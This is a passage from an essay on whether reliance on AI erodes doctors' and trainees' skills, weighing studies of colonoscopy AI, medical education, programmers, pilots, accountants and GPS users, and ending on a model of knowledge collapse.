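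A Japanese study is closer to the Polish one, because the doctors kept using AI throughout. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single centre that had AI in half of its examination rooms. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), 53 doctors did the 4,712 colonoscopies analysed. Over three years, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline. Doctors who started with a detection rate of 25% or more improved in those rooms, and the others stayed about the same.

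Pedersen and colleagues point out that three years of ordinary improvement could have hidden a loss here too. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial that welcomed the findings, acknowledges that some of the system's developers were on the research team.

A letter published in February 2026, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy*, draws a less comforting conclusion from the same data. Doctors in the rooms without AI had found more of the larger adenomas and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter attributes this to AI distracting doctors with trivial growths, so that they miss dangerous ones. A difference that large may instead mean that the rooms without AI had sicker patients, since the researchers matched the groups but did not assign patients at random. Even if the letter is right, it concerns how doctors perform with AI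 on, and the Japanese results still give no sign that their unaided work got worse.

The one study that found a decline lasted a few months, and its result has several other possible explanations. Two longer studies found no decline, but none of the three can rule out a modest loss.

### Whether doctors had anything to depend on

The experienced Norwegians did no better with AI than without it. Margondai and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ladabaum and colleagues, run under ordinary clinical conditions, in which AI assistance also did not improve detection. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population* reports a randomised trial at centres that were already good at finding adenomas. AI did not significantly raise the detection rate there, though doctors found more adenomas in total, most of them tiny.

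Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. They suspect such trials exaggerate the benefit, because doctors who use AI for half their patients may do worse than usual with the other half. In their own data, AI looked helpful compared with unaided colonoscopies from the same months (25.3% against 22.4%), but not compared with those from before AI was introduced.

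Margondai and colleagues think Ladabaum's result complicates the story in which AI helps doctors and they then come to depend on it. It does, but a doctor can relax because she expects help, even if the help is no good. Patients would then be worse off on days without AI and no better off on days with it. Nobody would have gained from the delegation, which is a worse outcome than the trade-off the opposing view defends.

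### What reviewers and clinicians think

Heudel and colleagues concluded that the studies were few but consistently showed that AI could impair doctors' performance or reduce their chances to keep up their skills. Besides the Polish study, a summary of their review, *Artificial intelligence in medicine*, cites a 12% rise in needless recalls when radiologists received wrong AI prompts, and pathologists who reversed more than 30% of their diagnoses under time pressure. The radiologists erred while the AI was misleading them, and the pathology result appears to be of the same kind. These are examples of automation bias and do not show how well the same doctors would have done alone.

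Sánchez (October 2026) more cautiously graded the evidence for skill loss as a "signal", his term for a claim that rests on a single study or on a design open to other explanations. He said his search had found only the Polish study on the question, so he missed the reassuring results from Norway and Japan. *Artificial intelligence and deskilling in medicine* (Monteith, Glenn and colleagues, 2026) argued for concern without new data and did not consider what skills doctors might gain. *AI-induced Deskilling in Medicine* (Natali, Marconi and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the loss of existing skills together with the loss of chances to learn skills in the first place, a problem mainly for trainees.

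In March 2026, Ipsos surveyed 203 doctors and 152 nurses in the United States for Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report*, and 77% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses were concerned about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer sells reference tools to clinicians, so it has a commercial interest in how they feel about rival AI products.

Scientific American described these people as worried about losing their own skills, but the published question was about concern over "deskilling" and didn't specify whose skills. This makes a large difference to the answers. In the AMA survey, far more doctors were concerned about trainees' skills than about their own, with concern about colleagues' skills (40%) in between. Doctors may be right that their own skills are safer, or they may be bad at noticing their own decline. Surveys of concern cannot show whether anyone has lost a skill.

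### Spotting a growth and understanding a disease

If later trials confirm the Polish result and show that it lasts, the doctors will be missing growths they would once have seen. They will still know that an adenoma can become a cancer, why removing it prevents this, and what to do for a patient whose adenomas keep coming back. On Stuart's account, their trained eye was itself a kind of understanding, but only of what growths look like on a screen. The argument about helplessness, however, depends on doctors losing their understanding of treatments.

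That understanding might hold up better than the ability to spot adenomas. A doctor uses her knowledge of disease whenever she explains a treatment to a patient or argues with a colleague, and AI does not take over all of those occasions. But research on pilots suggests it might hold up worse. Sánchez points out that an endoscopist can check a box on the screen by looking at the spot it marks, whereas checking a chatbot's diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. A busy doctor therefore has more to gain by skipping the check, and she loses some practice in reasoning each time she does.

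Researchers could test this by giving doctors cases in which the usual treatment has failed, once before they start using a chatbot and again after a year of use, and comparing their unaided answers. Sánchez searched four databases in the summer of 2026 and found no such study of reasoning.

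## How trainees may never gain the understanding

Most of the doctors in the colonoscopy studies had learned to find growths before they used AI. Medical students now have chatbots from their first year, so some may never develop the abilities that older doctors fear losing. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey of graduate medical trainees in which 85.5% used AI for clinical decisions, academic writing and research, but 97.1% had received no formal teaching about AI.

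### How a trainee learns to diagnose

Chest pain is hard for a beginner to diagnose because it has many causes. BMJ's *Don't let AI steal your first thought* (2026) cites an American study of almost 43 million emergency visits for chest pain. Only 5.1% ended in a diagnosis of acute coronary syndrome (a heart attack or a closely related condition), and more than half had causes outside the heart.

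Suppose a student sees a woman of 35 with chest pain and lists a strained muscle, acid reflux and a heart attack as possible causes. Her supervisor asks why the patient is also short of breath. The student doesn't know, so she goes back and learns that the patient took a long flight two days ago and has a sore calf. A blood clot may have travelled from the leg to the lung. The student puts this at the top of her list and works out that she missed it because she never asked what could cause both the pain and the breathlessness.

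Over hundreds of cases, a trainee builds up what educators call illness scripts, mental summaries of who gets a disease, how it begins and what separates it from diseases that look similar. Greengrass (2026), in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, argues that these scripts form through the work of proposing diagnoses and telling them apart. He also cites research showing that knowing biology helps doctors make sense of difficult or unfamiliar cases. A student who knows how a clot blocks blood flow through the lung can see why a patient is breathless, and why a drug that prevents clotting might help.

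If an AI system supplies the list first, the clot may be on it from the start, and the patient may get her scan sooner. The student can still read the reasons and check them against what the patient says. She learns that the AI system's list was right, but because she never committed to a list of her own, she has no mistake to correct and doesn't find out what she would have missed.

Greengrass accepts that senior doctors have always given students answers too, but holds that the source of the help matters less than whether the student tries to work out the possibilities first. A supervisor can wait for that attempt, whereas a chatbot usually answers as soon as someone asks, and students have good reasons to ask early. In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Artificial intelligence is changing how we learn medicine* (2025), a third-year student describes having to review patients' charts, take brief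 histories and prepare a presentation for 9 a.m. A few keywords would produce a fact sheet with examinations to perform and tests to consider.

### Never-skilling and mis-skilling

The student who never makes her own list is at risk of never-skilling, which would leave her not knowing what to look for as a doctor. Mis-skilling is learning something false or distorted from AI errors. For example, many patients with a clot in the lung have no leg symptoms. If a chatbot kept telling her that such a clot was unlikely without a painful leg, she might take this as a rule and still apply it years later without the chatbot. She would then be looking for the wrong thing, and might teach her own students to do the same.

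Never-skilling is hard to distinguish from deskilling, since a doctor who never learned about a disease and one who has forgotten it may fail the same test. Greengrass suggests comparing how fast the two doctors then learn the material. People tend to relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, even when they can't recall any of it, so he predicts that the doctor who once had the illness script will regain it faster than the other doctor acquires it. If he is right, a profession that had fallen out of practice could recover much faster than one whose members had never learned.

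Never-skilling can also affect experienced doctors. A senior doctor is a beginner with an unfamiliar disease, and Greengrass thinks doctors may seek the most help in the cases that would teach them the most. The questions doctors ask OpenEvidence are consistent with this, because many of them are outside the asker's specialty.

Greengrass credits Berzin and Topol, who wrote about these terms in the Lancet in October 2025, with introducing them. But Abdulnour, Gin and Boscardin had published a review in the New England Journal of Medicine that August, and Medical Brief's account of it lists de-skilling, never-skilling and mis-skilling together as problems for medical education. The review therefore has the better claim to having introduced the three terms as a set, although "deskilling" is a much older word.

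### False proficiency

In June 2026 Ke, Jin and colleagues warned of "false proficiency" among trainees in a Nature Medicine article, *AI-induced never-skilling in medical education*. OnlineMedEd, a medical teaching company, summarises false proficiency as competence that collapses without AI.

Supervisors could easily miss this, because they mostly see a trainee's notes and plans, and AI can make both look good. Tsim and colleagues describe a second-year resident whose AI-generated note was "flawless" in structure and detail, but who struggled to explain its reasoning. The trainee may not notice either. Tsim and colleagues also cite a 2019 study of 157 first-year students examining virtual patients, in which at least 95% overestimated how well they had done. The study didn't involve chatbots, but a student who already overrates herself is unlikely to realise how much of her success is due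 to a chatbot.

Ke and colleagues presented an argument, not an experiment. According to Greengrass, part of it rests on a finding from education research that guidance helpful to beginners can hinder more advanced learners. By itself, this finding is a reason to give beginners more help than experts, so the argument also depends on the claim that a finished list of diagnoses is the wrong kind of help. Gustavo Monnerat, a deputy editor at the Lancet, called Ke and colleagues' concern cautious but important. He added, in *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, that the effect of AI on learning depends on how and when teachers introduce it.

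### What programmers learned with and without AI

The clearest experiment on the question comes from software. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) ran a trial for the AI company Anthropic with 52 programmers who had never used Trio, a toolkit for writing programs that do several things at once. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to finish two tasks with Trio as quickly as possible, and all of them could search the web and read the instructions. A randomly chosen half also had a chatbot that could write the complete solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

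People who had used the chatbot averaged 50% on the quiz, while those who had worked without it averaged 67%. (The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17.) If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large in about one trial in a hundred. The chatbot group did not finish significantly faster, although four of the 26 people working without it ran out of time on the second task.

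The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them. The typical programmer in that group hit three errors, compared with one in the chatbot group, and fixing some of them required understanding the ideas that the quiz tested. The student with the chest-pain patient also learned from a mistake she had to sort out.

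Scores differed more between ways of using the chatbot than between the groups with and without AI. Four programmers had the chatbot write everything and averaged 39%. Another four repeatedly asked it to find and fix their errors. They took the longest and averaged 24%. Seven asked it only about concepts and wrote the code themselves, and they averaged 65%, about the same as people without AI. Two had it write the code, then questioned it until they understood the result, and averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and the programmers chose their own methods, so those who asked for explanations may have been keener or more able to begin with.

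Kevin Crowston, an information scientist at Syracuse University, told Scientific American that people in this position are "basically borrowing skills from the AI". Shen and Tamkin expected coding agents, which can do a whole task with little human involvement, to have a worse effect than chatbots. *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026) found that such agents made programmers more productive but harmed their understanding.

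### How far this applies to medicine

Finding an error in a program is a fair comparison with diagnosis, since both involve working back from a symptom to a cause. The effect also appears outside programming. Greengrass cites a study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school mathematics students with unrestricted AI did better during practice but worse once they lost it.

But the trial lasted about an hour, and its participants, who received a flat fee, had little reason to remember Trio afterwards. A medical student has years of repetition and teachers who ask questions, and she expects to need what she learns. Most of the programmers also had at least four years' experience, which made them more like qualified doctors learning about a new class of drugs than first-year students.

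Medical trainees who rely on AI also have fewer chances than programmers to discover what they don't know. A program that doesn't work often produces an error message within seconds, but a doctor who sends a patient home with the wrong diagnosis may never hear what happened.

Examinations without AI can catch some of this. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming contest website that does not enforce any ban on AI, and looked at who reached two international competitions that do ban it. The results fit the idea that supervised qualifying rounds admitted people who used AI to add to their practice and kept out those who used it to replace practice. Medical students also sit supervised examinations, but many of these are multiple-choice, so the examiners supply the list of possible diagnoses. A student could do well on them without learning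 to produce such a list herself.

### What medical students remember after using AI

Many studies of medical students measure how well they perform while using an AI system. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, for example, students with a chatbot diagnosed more accurately than students without one or the chatbot alone. Better accuracy is good for patients but does not show whether the students learned anything. A few studies have tested students again later.

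Kalam, Masoud and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT as a Learning Tool for Medical Students*, gave 33 first-year students at Georgetown University a ten-question quiz. Ten students, chosen at random, could use ChatGPT, twelve could use other websites and eleven could use their course materials. The groups averaged 9.6, 9.1 and 6.6 correct answers. A week later they took the same quiz with no help, and the averages fell to 6.2, 5.6 and 4.4. The trial was too small to show whether the differences between groups on the second quiz were more than chance, but it gave no sign that ChatGPT had done harm. However, every group could look up answers during the first quiz, so no student had to work them out unaided.

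Students in southern India seemed to gain much more. In *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Versus Traditional Learning and Long-Term Knowledge Retention*, Padmavathi, Murugan and colleagues (2026) had second-year students study one family of antibiotics from textbooks for an hour and, at least a month later, another family with a chatbot for an hour. A month after each session, the 99 students who took both tests averaged 7.8 marks out of 30 on the textbook topic and 15.5 on the chatbot topic. The material included how the drugs work, so the result bears directly on understanding treatments.

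The comparison was not randomised, and everyone used the chatbot second. By then they had practised the style of test, and the second family of drugs may have been easier to remember. The teachers had also shown them how to ask specific questions and request detailed explanations, an approach similar to that of the better-scoring programmers. Padmavathi and colleagues accept that their results do not show AI caused the improvement.

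Students can also make their own attempt first and then ask AI to comment on it, so they still do the step they would skip if AI supplied the list first. A randomised trial, *ChatGPT versus expert feedback on clinical reasoning questions*, found that students did about equally well with either kind of feedback, though expert feedback was better for complicated cases.

None of these studies followed trainees through months of seeing patients with AI and then tested how well they reasoned without it. The closest is a year-long study by Xin and colleagues of 372 senior students who used AI under supervision on hospital rotations. *Reconciling how clinical reasoning is learned in the age of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Sui and colleagues, 2026) reports that students who engaged more with AI later scored higher on AI literacy, which went with higher scores for critical thinking. But the students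 rated themselves, and false proficiency would also raise their ratings.

### Whether trainees catch AI errors

Trainees may be especially prone to automation bias because they have less knowledge to check a wrong answer against. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 111 inexperienced medical students to three groups, which answered 25 exam-style cases with no AI explanations, correct ones, or plausible but misleading ones. The misleading explanations significantly reduced accuracy, while the correct ones did not significantly improve it. According to Ong and colleagues, students who read misleading explanations tended to be confident whether they were right or wrong.

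This trial shows only automation bias, though Tsim and colleagues cite it as an example of mis-skilling. The students made their mistakes with the misleading explanation in front of them. To show mis-skilling, the researchers would have had to test the students again later without AI and find them repeating the same errors.

Students do not always defer to AI. *Awareness, attitudes, and utilization of large language models among healthcare students* describes a randomised trial by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students received feedback labelled as ChatGPT's on their diagnoses. They gave it less weight than people typically give to advice, and warnings that it might be wrong made little difference. However, students who distrust feedback labelled as ChatGPT's may still find a well-written explanation convincing.

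Expertise seems to help people resist wrong AI advice. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports on a study of skin diagnosis, published in August 2026, in which clinicians resisted such advice better than other people did. Participants also relied more on AI when they saw its explanation before forming their own view. If these findings are right, a trainee who always sees the AI system's answer first is more likely to accept its errors, and may also be slower to gain the knowledge that would help her spot them.

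### The surgeons who never learned to open the abdomen

Some trainees and teachers already see this as a personal problem. In Longreads' *If A.I. Can Diagnose Patients, What Are Doctors For?* (2025), Benjamin Popokh, a Texas medical student whose professors had asked his class to work through a case with AI, says he fears losing the ability to diagnose independently. Vikram Palit, a children's lung specialist in Australia, founded a successful health technology company, yet The Medical Republic's *The GP AI learning dilemma* reports that he was "profoundly unsettled" when he read the medical curriculum he was about to teach, and that the Nature Medicine article helped him explain why.

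Nabil Chehade's example of keyhole surgeons is a reason to worry less. They had never learned open surgery, but better technology let them handle many complications without it. "History repeats itself," he said in Tanner's account. Ong and colleagues mention the fear in the 1960s that calculators would ruin schoolchildren's arithmetic. The fear proved unfounded, but they add that schools adapted their teaching to protect the basic skills.

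AI may strengthen Chehade's point. Tanner mentions a Harvard-led study in which o1-preview, an OpenAI model from 2024, matched or outperformed doctors at emergency triage and managing cases. Newer models are far more capable. If AI systems become reliable enough, doctors may need to diagnose without AI about as rarely as keyhole surgeons need to open an abdomen.

Keyhole surgeons, however, replaced one surgical skill with another. They still had to know the same anatomy, recognise when something had gone wrong and decide what to do about it. A trainee who takes her diagnoses from a chatbot may gain some skill at questioning it, but she does not learn another way to diagnose. A surgeon also usually knows when an operation is beyond her, whereas a doctor who accepts a wrong diagnosis may not realise she needs help.

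During the fifteen or twenty years when keyhole surgery was improving, hospitals still employed plenty of older surgeons who could open an abdomen in an emergency. Doctors who trained before chatbots can provide similar backup for today's students, but most will have retired by the time those students are senior doctors.

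## What happened to pilots, accountants and navigators

Industry faced the problem of relying on an older generation's skills long before medicine did. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge worried that automated plants were running well partly because the people watching them had once run them by hand. She saw no reason to expect later operators to have the same skills.

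### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemicals and power. Engineers automate a plant partly because they consider its operators unreliable. But they can automate only what they know how to automate, so they leave the operators with whatever is too difficult or too rare. The operators also have to watch the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong, and Bainbridge argued that automation makes them worse at both.

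An experienced operator can move a process's output to a new level with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and has to correct herself. After years of only watching, the experienced operator may have become a beginner again. Because she takes over only when something is wrong with the plant, she has less skill than when she ran it by hand every day but needs more.

The same applies to her thinking. To deal with an unfamiliar fault, she has to work out a plan from what she knows about the process. People recall knowledge more easily if they use it often, and Bainbridge held that they develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing the results. People taught it in a classroom without practice remember little of it. The operator also lacks a picture of what the plant is doing at that moment. Operators who ran a plant by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes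 before their shift to get a feel for what it was doing.

Watching an automatic system is no easier, because people can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers add alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Making the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to correct. An AI system that kept adjusting a patient's doses could hide a worsening disease in the same way.

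Bainbridge's most awkward point for medicine is that a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than the operator, then asks the operator to make sure it decides correctly. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". The operator can't follow each decision in time, so she can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If her judgement wasn't good enough to make the decision, it is also unclear why it should be good enough to overrule the computer.

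Her last irony was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators the least practice. She suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for part of each shift or, failing that, practise on a simulator. Since unforeseen faults can't be simulated, she wanted the training to teach general problem-solving as well as responses to known faults.

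She reasoned from scattered studies and did not measure how much skill operators had lost. Researchers have come closer to measuring this in pilots.

### What airline pilots kept and lost

In an experiment published in 1971, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at remembering procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising that something was wrong.

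Airline pilots who use an autopilot haven't stopped flying, so they might keep more of these skills. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. Only two said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows which way to steer) switched off.

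The pilots still flew fairly well by hand. While approaching the airport area with both systems off, they made significant errors on 13 of 144 course, speed and altitude instructions, compared with 5 of 144 when the autopilot was flying. None of the differences was statistically significant, though Casner and colleagues thought the pilots were a little rusty.

The pilots then had to navigate without the computer that normally tracks the aircraft's position. All had learned to do this with radio beacons, but none still practised it. Fifteen of the 16 tuned the beacon correctly, so they had not forgotten how to work the equipment. But only one completed the exercise without a significant error. Four failed to set the final course printed on their chart, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. They had lost track of where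 they were and what they needed to do next.

Casner and colleagues also disabled the system that alerts pilots to instrument failures, and introduced three failures. The pilots almost always noticed something was odd, but were worse at dealing with it. When one altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude, although other altimeters were working. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 pilots flew so close to a stall that the control column shook to warn them. (In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle to hold the aircraft up.) Half the pilots set off this warning at least four times.

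If doctors are like pilots, the ability to spot a growth on a screen may survive automation better than the ability to work out why a treatment has failed. A pilot scans instruments largely by trained habit, but has to reason from conflicting signs to diagnose a faulty one.

But Casner and colleagues tested each pilot on one day, had no earlier scores to compare, and did not test pilots who had spent their careers in less automated aircraft. Some of these errors may therefore be ones that airline pilots have always made. Pilots whose minds wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. The researchers took this as a sign that following what the automation is doing helps pilots keep their skills, but it could equally mean that inattentive people navigate badly. Pilots who said they practised with puzzling instrument readings did no better on the three failures than those who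 did not, perhaps because their airlines rehearsed only a few familiar ones.

### Air France 447

False airspeed readings contributed to the crash of Air France flight 447 on 1 June 2009. The plane was crossing the Atlantic from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. According to the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the autopilot disconnected. The captain was resting, and two co-pilots were at the controls.

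The co-pilot who was flying pulled the nose up, and the aircraft climbed about 3,000 feet and lost speed. The airspeed display on the left was wrong for only 29 seconds. A stall warning then sounded for 54 seconds, and neither man mentioned it. A pilot has to lower the nose to recover from a stall, but the co-pilot mostly kept raising it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. Less than three minutes later the aircraft hit the sea, killing everyone on board. The BEA concluded that the crew never understood that they were stalling.

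The BEA's findings fit never-skilling at least as well as deskilling. Both co-pilots had done a simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed in the months before the accident, but neither had practised the procedure, or flying by hand, at high altitude. They first faced the problem under those conditions at night over the ocean. More broadly, an internal Air France review found that some long-haul pilots flew poorly and that there had been a notable loss of "general aeronautical knowledge".

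The aircraft's design also made the crew's task harder. It displayed no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. When the measured speed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the sensor readings that the stall warning relied on, so the warning stopped while the aircraft was deep in a stall. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the right thing to do, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he seems to have responded by pulling the nose back up.

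Before the accident, other crews had lost their airspeed readings at cruising altitude. They too had often failed to apply the correct procedure or treated the stall warning as false, but they had stayed close to their intended path. The weakness was therefore more common than the accident alone would suggest, and it usually did no harm.

### Flying by hand on purpose

The BEA recommended regular exercises in recovering from stalls by hand, including at high altitude. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had similar concerns. Its alert *Manual Flight Operations* (2013) cited an increase in manual handling errors and encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when their workload was low.

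The FAA's later advice, in *Flightpath Management* (2022), goes further. It says that every pilot should be fully capable of flying the aircraft by hand, and that airlines should encourage pilots to fly whole departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically, and perhaps an entire flight. The FAA advises against setting a quota of hours without sound evidence for the number. It also wants airlines to surprise pilots in training, because pilots know the standard exercises so well that these may not reveal their real skill.

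Most of this advice is not binding, though US rules require training in stalls and in flying without reliable airspeed. The FAA also treats manual flying as partly mental. It says accident and incident reports show a pattern of manual flying errors in abnormal situations, related to weak cognitive skills. This agrees with what Casner and colleagues saw in the simulator.

Yet flying became much safer as automation spread, and an airline passenger today is many times less likely to be killed than one in the 1970s. Automation is only part of the reason, because engines, weather forecasts and pilot training also improved over those decades. But the FAA itself wrote in its alert that automatic flight systems have improved safety, which fairly supports the opposing view. Passengers may have gained far more from automation than they lost through any decline in pilots' skill. The gain is also easy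 to underestimate, because investigators study the crashes blamed on rusty pilots but have no record of those an autopilot prevented.

The accident rate, however, measures how well pilots perform with automation that nearly always works. It is weak evidence of how the same pilots would manage without it. Airlines also kept trained pilots in the cockpit and paid for simulators throughout this period. Their record is good evidence that a profession can automate most of its work and become safer while its members keep practising, but not that pilots could have stopped practising.

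### The accountants who had to start again

Accountants at a Finnish company had to work without their automation for years. *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2018) describes the company, an IT services firm with almost 1,000 employees. For more than a decade, it had used a specialised program to account for fixed assets, such as equipment, whose cost a business writes off over several years. The program calculated the write-offs for both the company's accounts and its tax return, and filled in the tax forms. Finnish rules allow the two amounts to differ, so a small mistake can grow into a mismatch that is hard to trace.

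The program was so reliable that the accountants stopped thinking about what it did. It even prepared answers to questions the tax office was likely to ask. It also explained its reasoning, but one accountant rarely looked at the explanations because, she said half-jokingly, "the software was so perfect". When the tax rules changed, the accountants went to training sessions but got little out of them, since they knew the program would handle the changes.

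In 2015 the company replaced the software with a general accounting system that left people to do much of the old software's work in spreadsheets. One accountant found that she had forgotten how to do this work, an example of deskilling. A colleague had never learned it because she had always used the software, which is called never-skilling.

The accountants couldn't say what they needed from the new system because they did not know everything the old one had done. The people planning the change left out what they took to be a "luxury feature", but it was the function that allocated the differences between the two sets of figures. Nobody made these allocations for a year or more, and the accountants found out only when the numbers in the balance sheet didn't match.

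The accountants recovered in several ways. They read the regulations, copied the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and compared their new calculations with the program's past records. They worked through problems together and wrote manuals for one another. Their employer sent them on courses and, for the hardest cases, paid for advice from the company that had made the program.

The decision to drop the program frustrated their manager, but he saw some good in it, because his staff could now question a strange number produced by software. He still thought the firm should automate more, because manual work took so much time that it threatened thin profit margins. A hospital manager might well choose to automate more too.

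Only three of the people interviewed had used both systems, and nobody had tested their skills before or after the change. The missing allocations are stronger evidence than the accountants' reports of what they had forgotten. They show that the team had stopped doing a necessary part of its job and had not known that this part existed.

### Drivers with satellite navigation

The evidence that satellite navigation harms people's sense of direction is weaker than the evidence on pilots. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020), in *Habitual use of GPS negatively impacts spatial memory during self-guided navigation*, tested 50 regular drivers in Montreal, aged 19 to 35, in virtual mazes surrounded by mountains, trees and other landmarks. Drivers could find hidden objects by learning where they lay relative to the landmarks, or by memorising a series of turns. Following spoken directions in a car is more like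 memorising turns, and gives the driver less reason to build a mental map.

Drivers who had used satellite navigation for more hours in their lives tended to rely less on landmarks and draw poorer maps of the maze, but these links were weak. About three years later, the researchers retested 13 of the 50 drivers. Those who had used satellite navigation more in the meantime had declined more on three of the eleven measures, including map drawing. With so few people, one or two unusual drivers could have produced much of that result.

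Dahmani and Bohbot argue that satellite navigation caused the decline. They reason that if people with poor spatial memory simply used it more, heavier users would have rated their own sense of direction lower, which they didn't. But these ratings were a poor guide to ability. In one of the mazes, people who thought they had a good sense of direction did somewhat worse on a test of their memory of the landmarks. People with poor spatial memory might therefore use satellite navigation heavily without considering themselves bad navigators.

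*How is GPS used?* cites several other studies in which people who depended more on satellite navigation were worse at learning the layout of new places, or rated their sense of direction lower. These links also don't show whether the dependence or the weaker navigation came first. Dahmani and Bohbot did not test whether heavy users recover when they stop, so their study doesn't show how lasting such a loss would be.

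### Whether doctors could recover in the same way

The accountants recovered partly because other people still understood the work. The accountants could take courses and hire the program's makers, who knew the tax rules because they had built them into it. Medicine will have plenty of such people until the doctors who trained before chatbots retire. A medical AI company may also be less help than the Finnish software firm was, since its engineers can train a system to recommend treatments without knowing why it recommends one over another.

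It also helped that people had written the program's rules. The accountants could work backwards from its old tax forms because they could find the reason for each figure. The BEA could likewise explain why the stall warning went silent. Much of a medical chatbot's advice similarly comes from guidelines and trials, which doctors would still have if their hospital lost the chatbot.

The invented lung treatment is different, because no person wrote the rules that led to it. Doctors could keep giving the same two drugs by following the AI system's past recommendations, but those might be little help in treating the patients who had stopped responding.

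Retraining would be harder for the same reason. Engineers can build a flight simulator because they know how an aircraft behaves, and medical teachers can write practice cases about diseases they understand. No person could write a useful exercise on why the lung drugs fail. An AI system might, but the trainee would then need the system to tell her whether her answer was right.

People also have to notice that they need to relearn something. A driver without satellite navigation soon knows that she is lost. The accountants took a year or more to discover their mistake, even though they had a balance sheet that was supposed to match. Doctors often have no such check on a single patient, who may get worse because the treatment was wrong or because the disease was severe.

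Finally, the accountants had time to correct their figures, and doing so late mostly meant extra work. The crew of Air France 447 had less than four and a half minutes, so only skills they already had could have saved them. A doctor in an emergency is in much the same position. Doctors treating slower diseases have longer, but it takes many years to train a specialist, and a specialty that had stopped training people would have to start with very few teachers. Bainbridge noted that operators can shut down some plants when the automation fails, whereas an aircraft in the air has to keep flying. Hospitals can postpone some operations, but they would have to keep treating other patients while their doctors relearned medicine.

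## How a profession's shared knowledge could run down

Doctors who relearned medicine from old textbooks would learn what was known when the books were last revised. By then, new infections might have appeared and bacteria might have become resistant to the drugs in the books. A profession has to keep learning just to know as much as it did before. The third step of the argument for helplessness is that medicine will stop keeping up with such changes, because fewer people will do the reasoning that produces general knowledge.

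Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modeled this step mathematically in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, AI could improve people's decisions at first and still leave a community with no general knowledge in the long run, an outcome they call knowledge collapse. They did not fit the model to data.

### What one doctor's effort does for the others

In the model, a doctor needs both the profession's shared general knowledge and facts about the patient, such as symptoms and physical condition, to treat the patient well. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that the facts about the patient are useless without general knowledge, since a doctor who misunderstands a disease may be unable to treat it however carefully she has noted the symptoms. General knowledge can be useful on its own, because it lets a doctor give basic treatment without a careful examination.

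Working out a hard case produces both kinds. Suppose a patient on the two lung drugs from the invented case gets worse, and his doctor spends an evening finding out that his indigestion tablets stop his body absorbing one of the drugs. He benefits at once. Other doctors' patients benefit too if she tells her colleagues or writes up the case, but she gains almost nothing from sharing what she found.

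If an AI system had told her to raise his dose, he might have done just as well, and she would have had her evening free. But no doctor would have learned about the indigestion tablets. In the model, this happens even if doctors are neither lazy nor gullible. Each of them is right to take good advice, and each one's contribution to general knowledge is too small for her to notice its absence, so the loss appears only when all of them do the same.

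### How the stock of knowledge changes

The model follows general knowledge from one period to the next with a single equation:

1/X(next) = 1/(X + λIe) + Σ²

- X is the stock of general knowledge. It measures how precise the community's best estimate of the truth is, so 1/X measures how uncertain that estimate is.
- e is the effort that each person puts into learning.
- λ is how much public knowledge a unit of effort yields.
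- I is how widely people pool what they learn. It is larger if doctors everywhere read the same journals than if each hospital keeps its findings to itself.
- Σ² is how fast knowledge goes out of date.

The product λIe is the new knowledge that people add in one period. The term Σ² represents changes in the world, such as a new disease, that make existing knowledge less useful even though nobody forgets it.

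Suppose Σ² is 0.1 and effort stays fixed, with λIe at 2. If X starts at 3.58, the period's learning raises it to 5.58. The world then changes, which adds 0.1 to the uncertainty, 1/X, and raises it from 0.179 to 0.279. This brings X back to 3.58, so learning exactly makes up for what has gone out of date.

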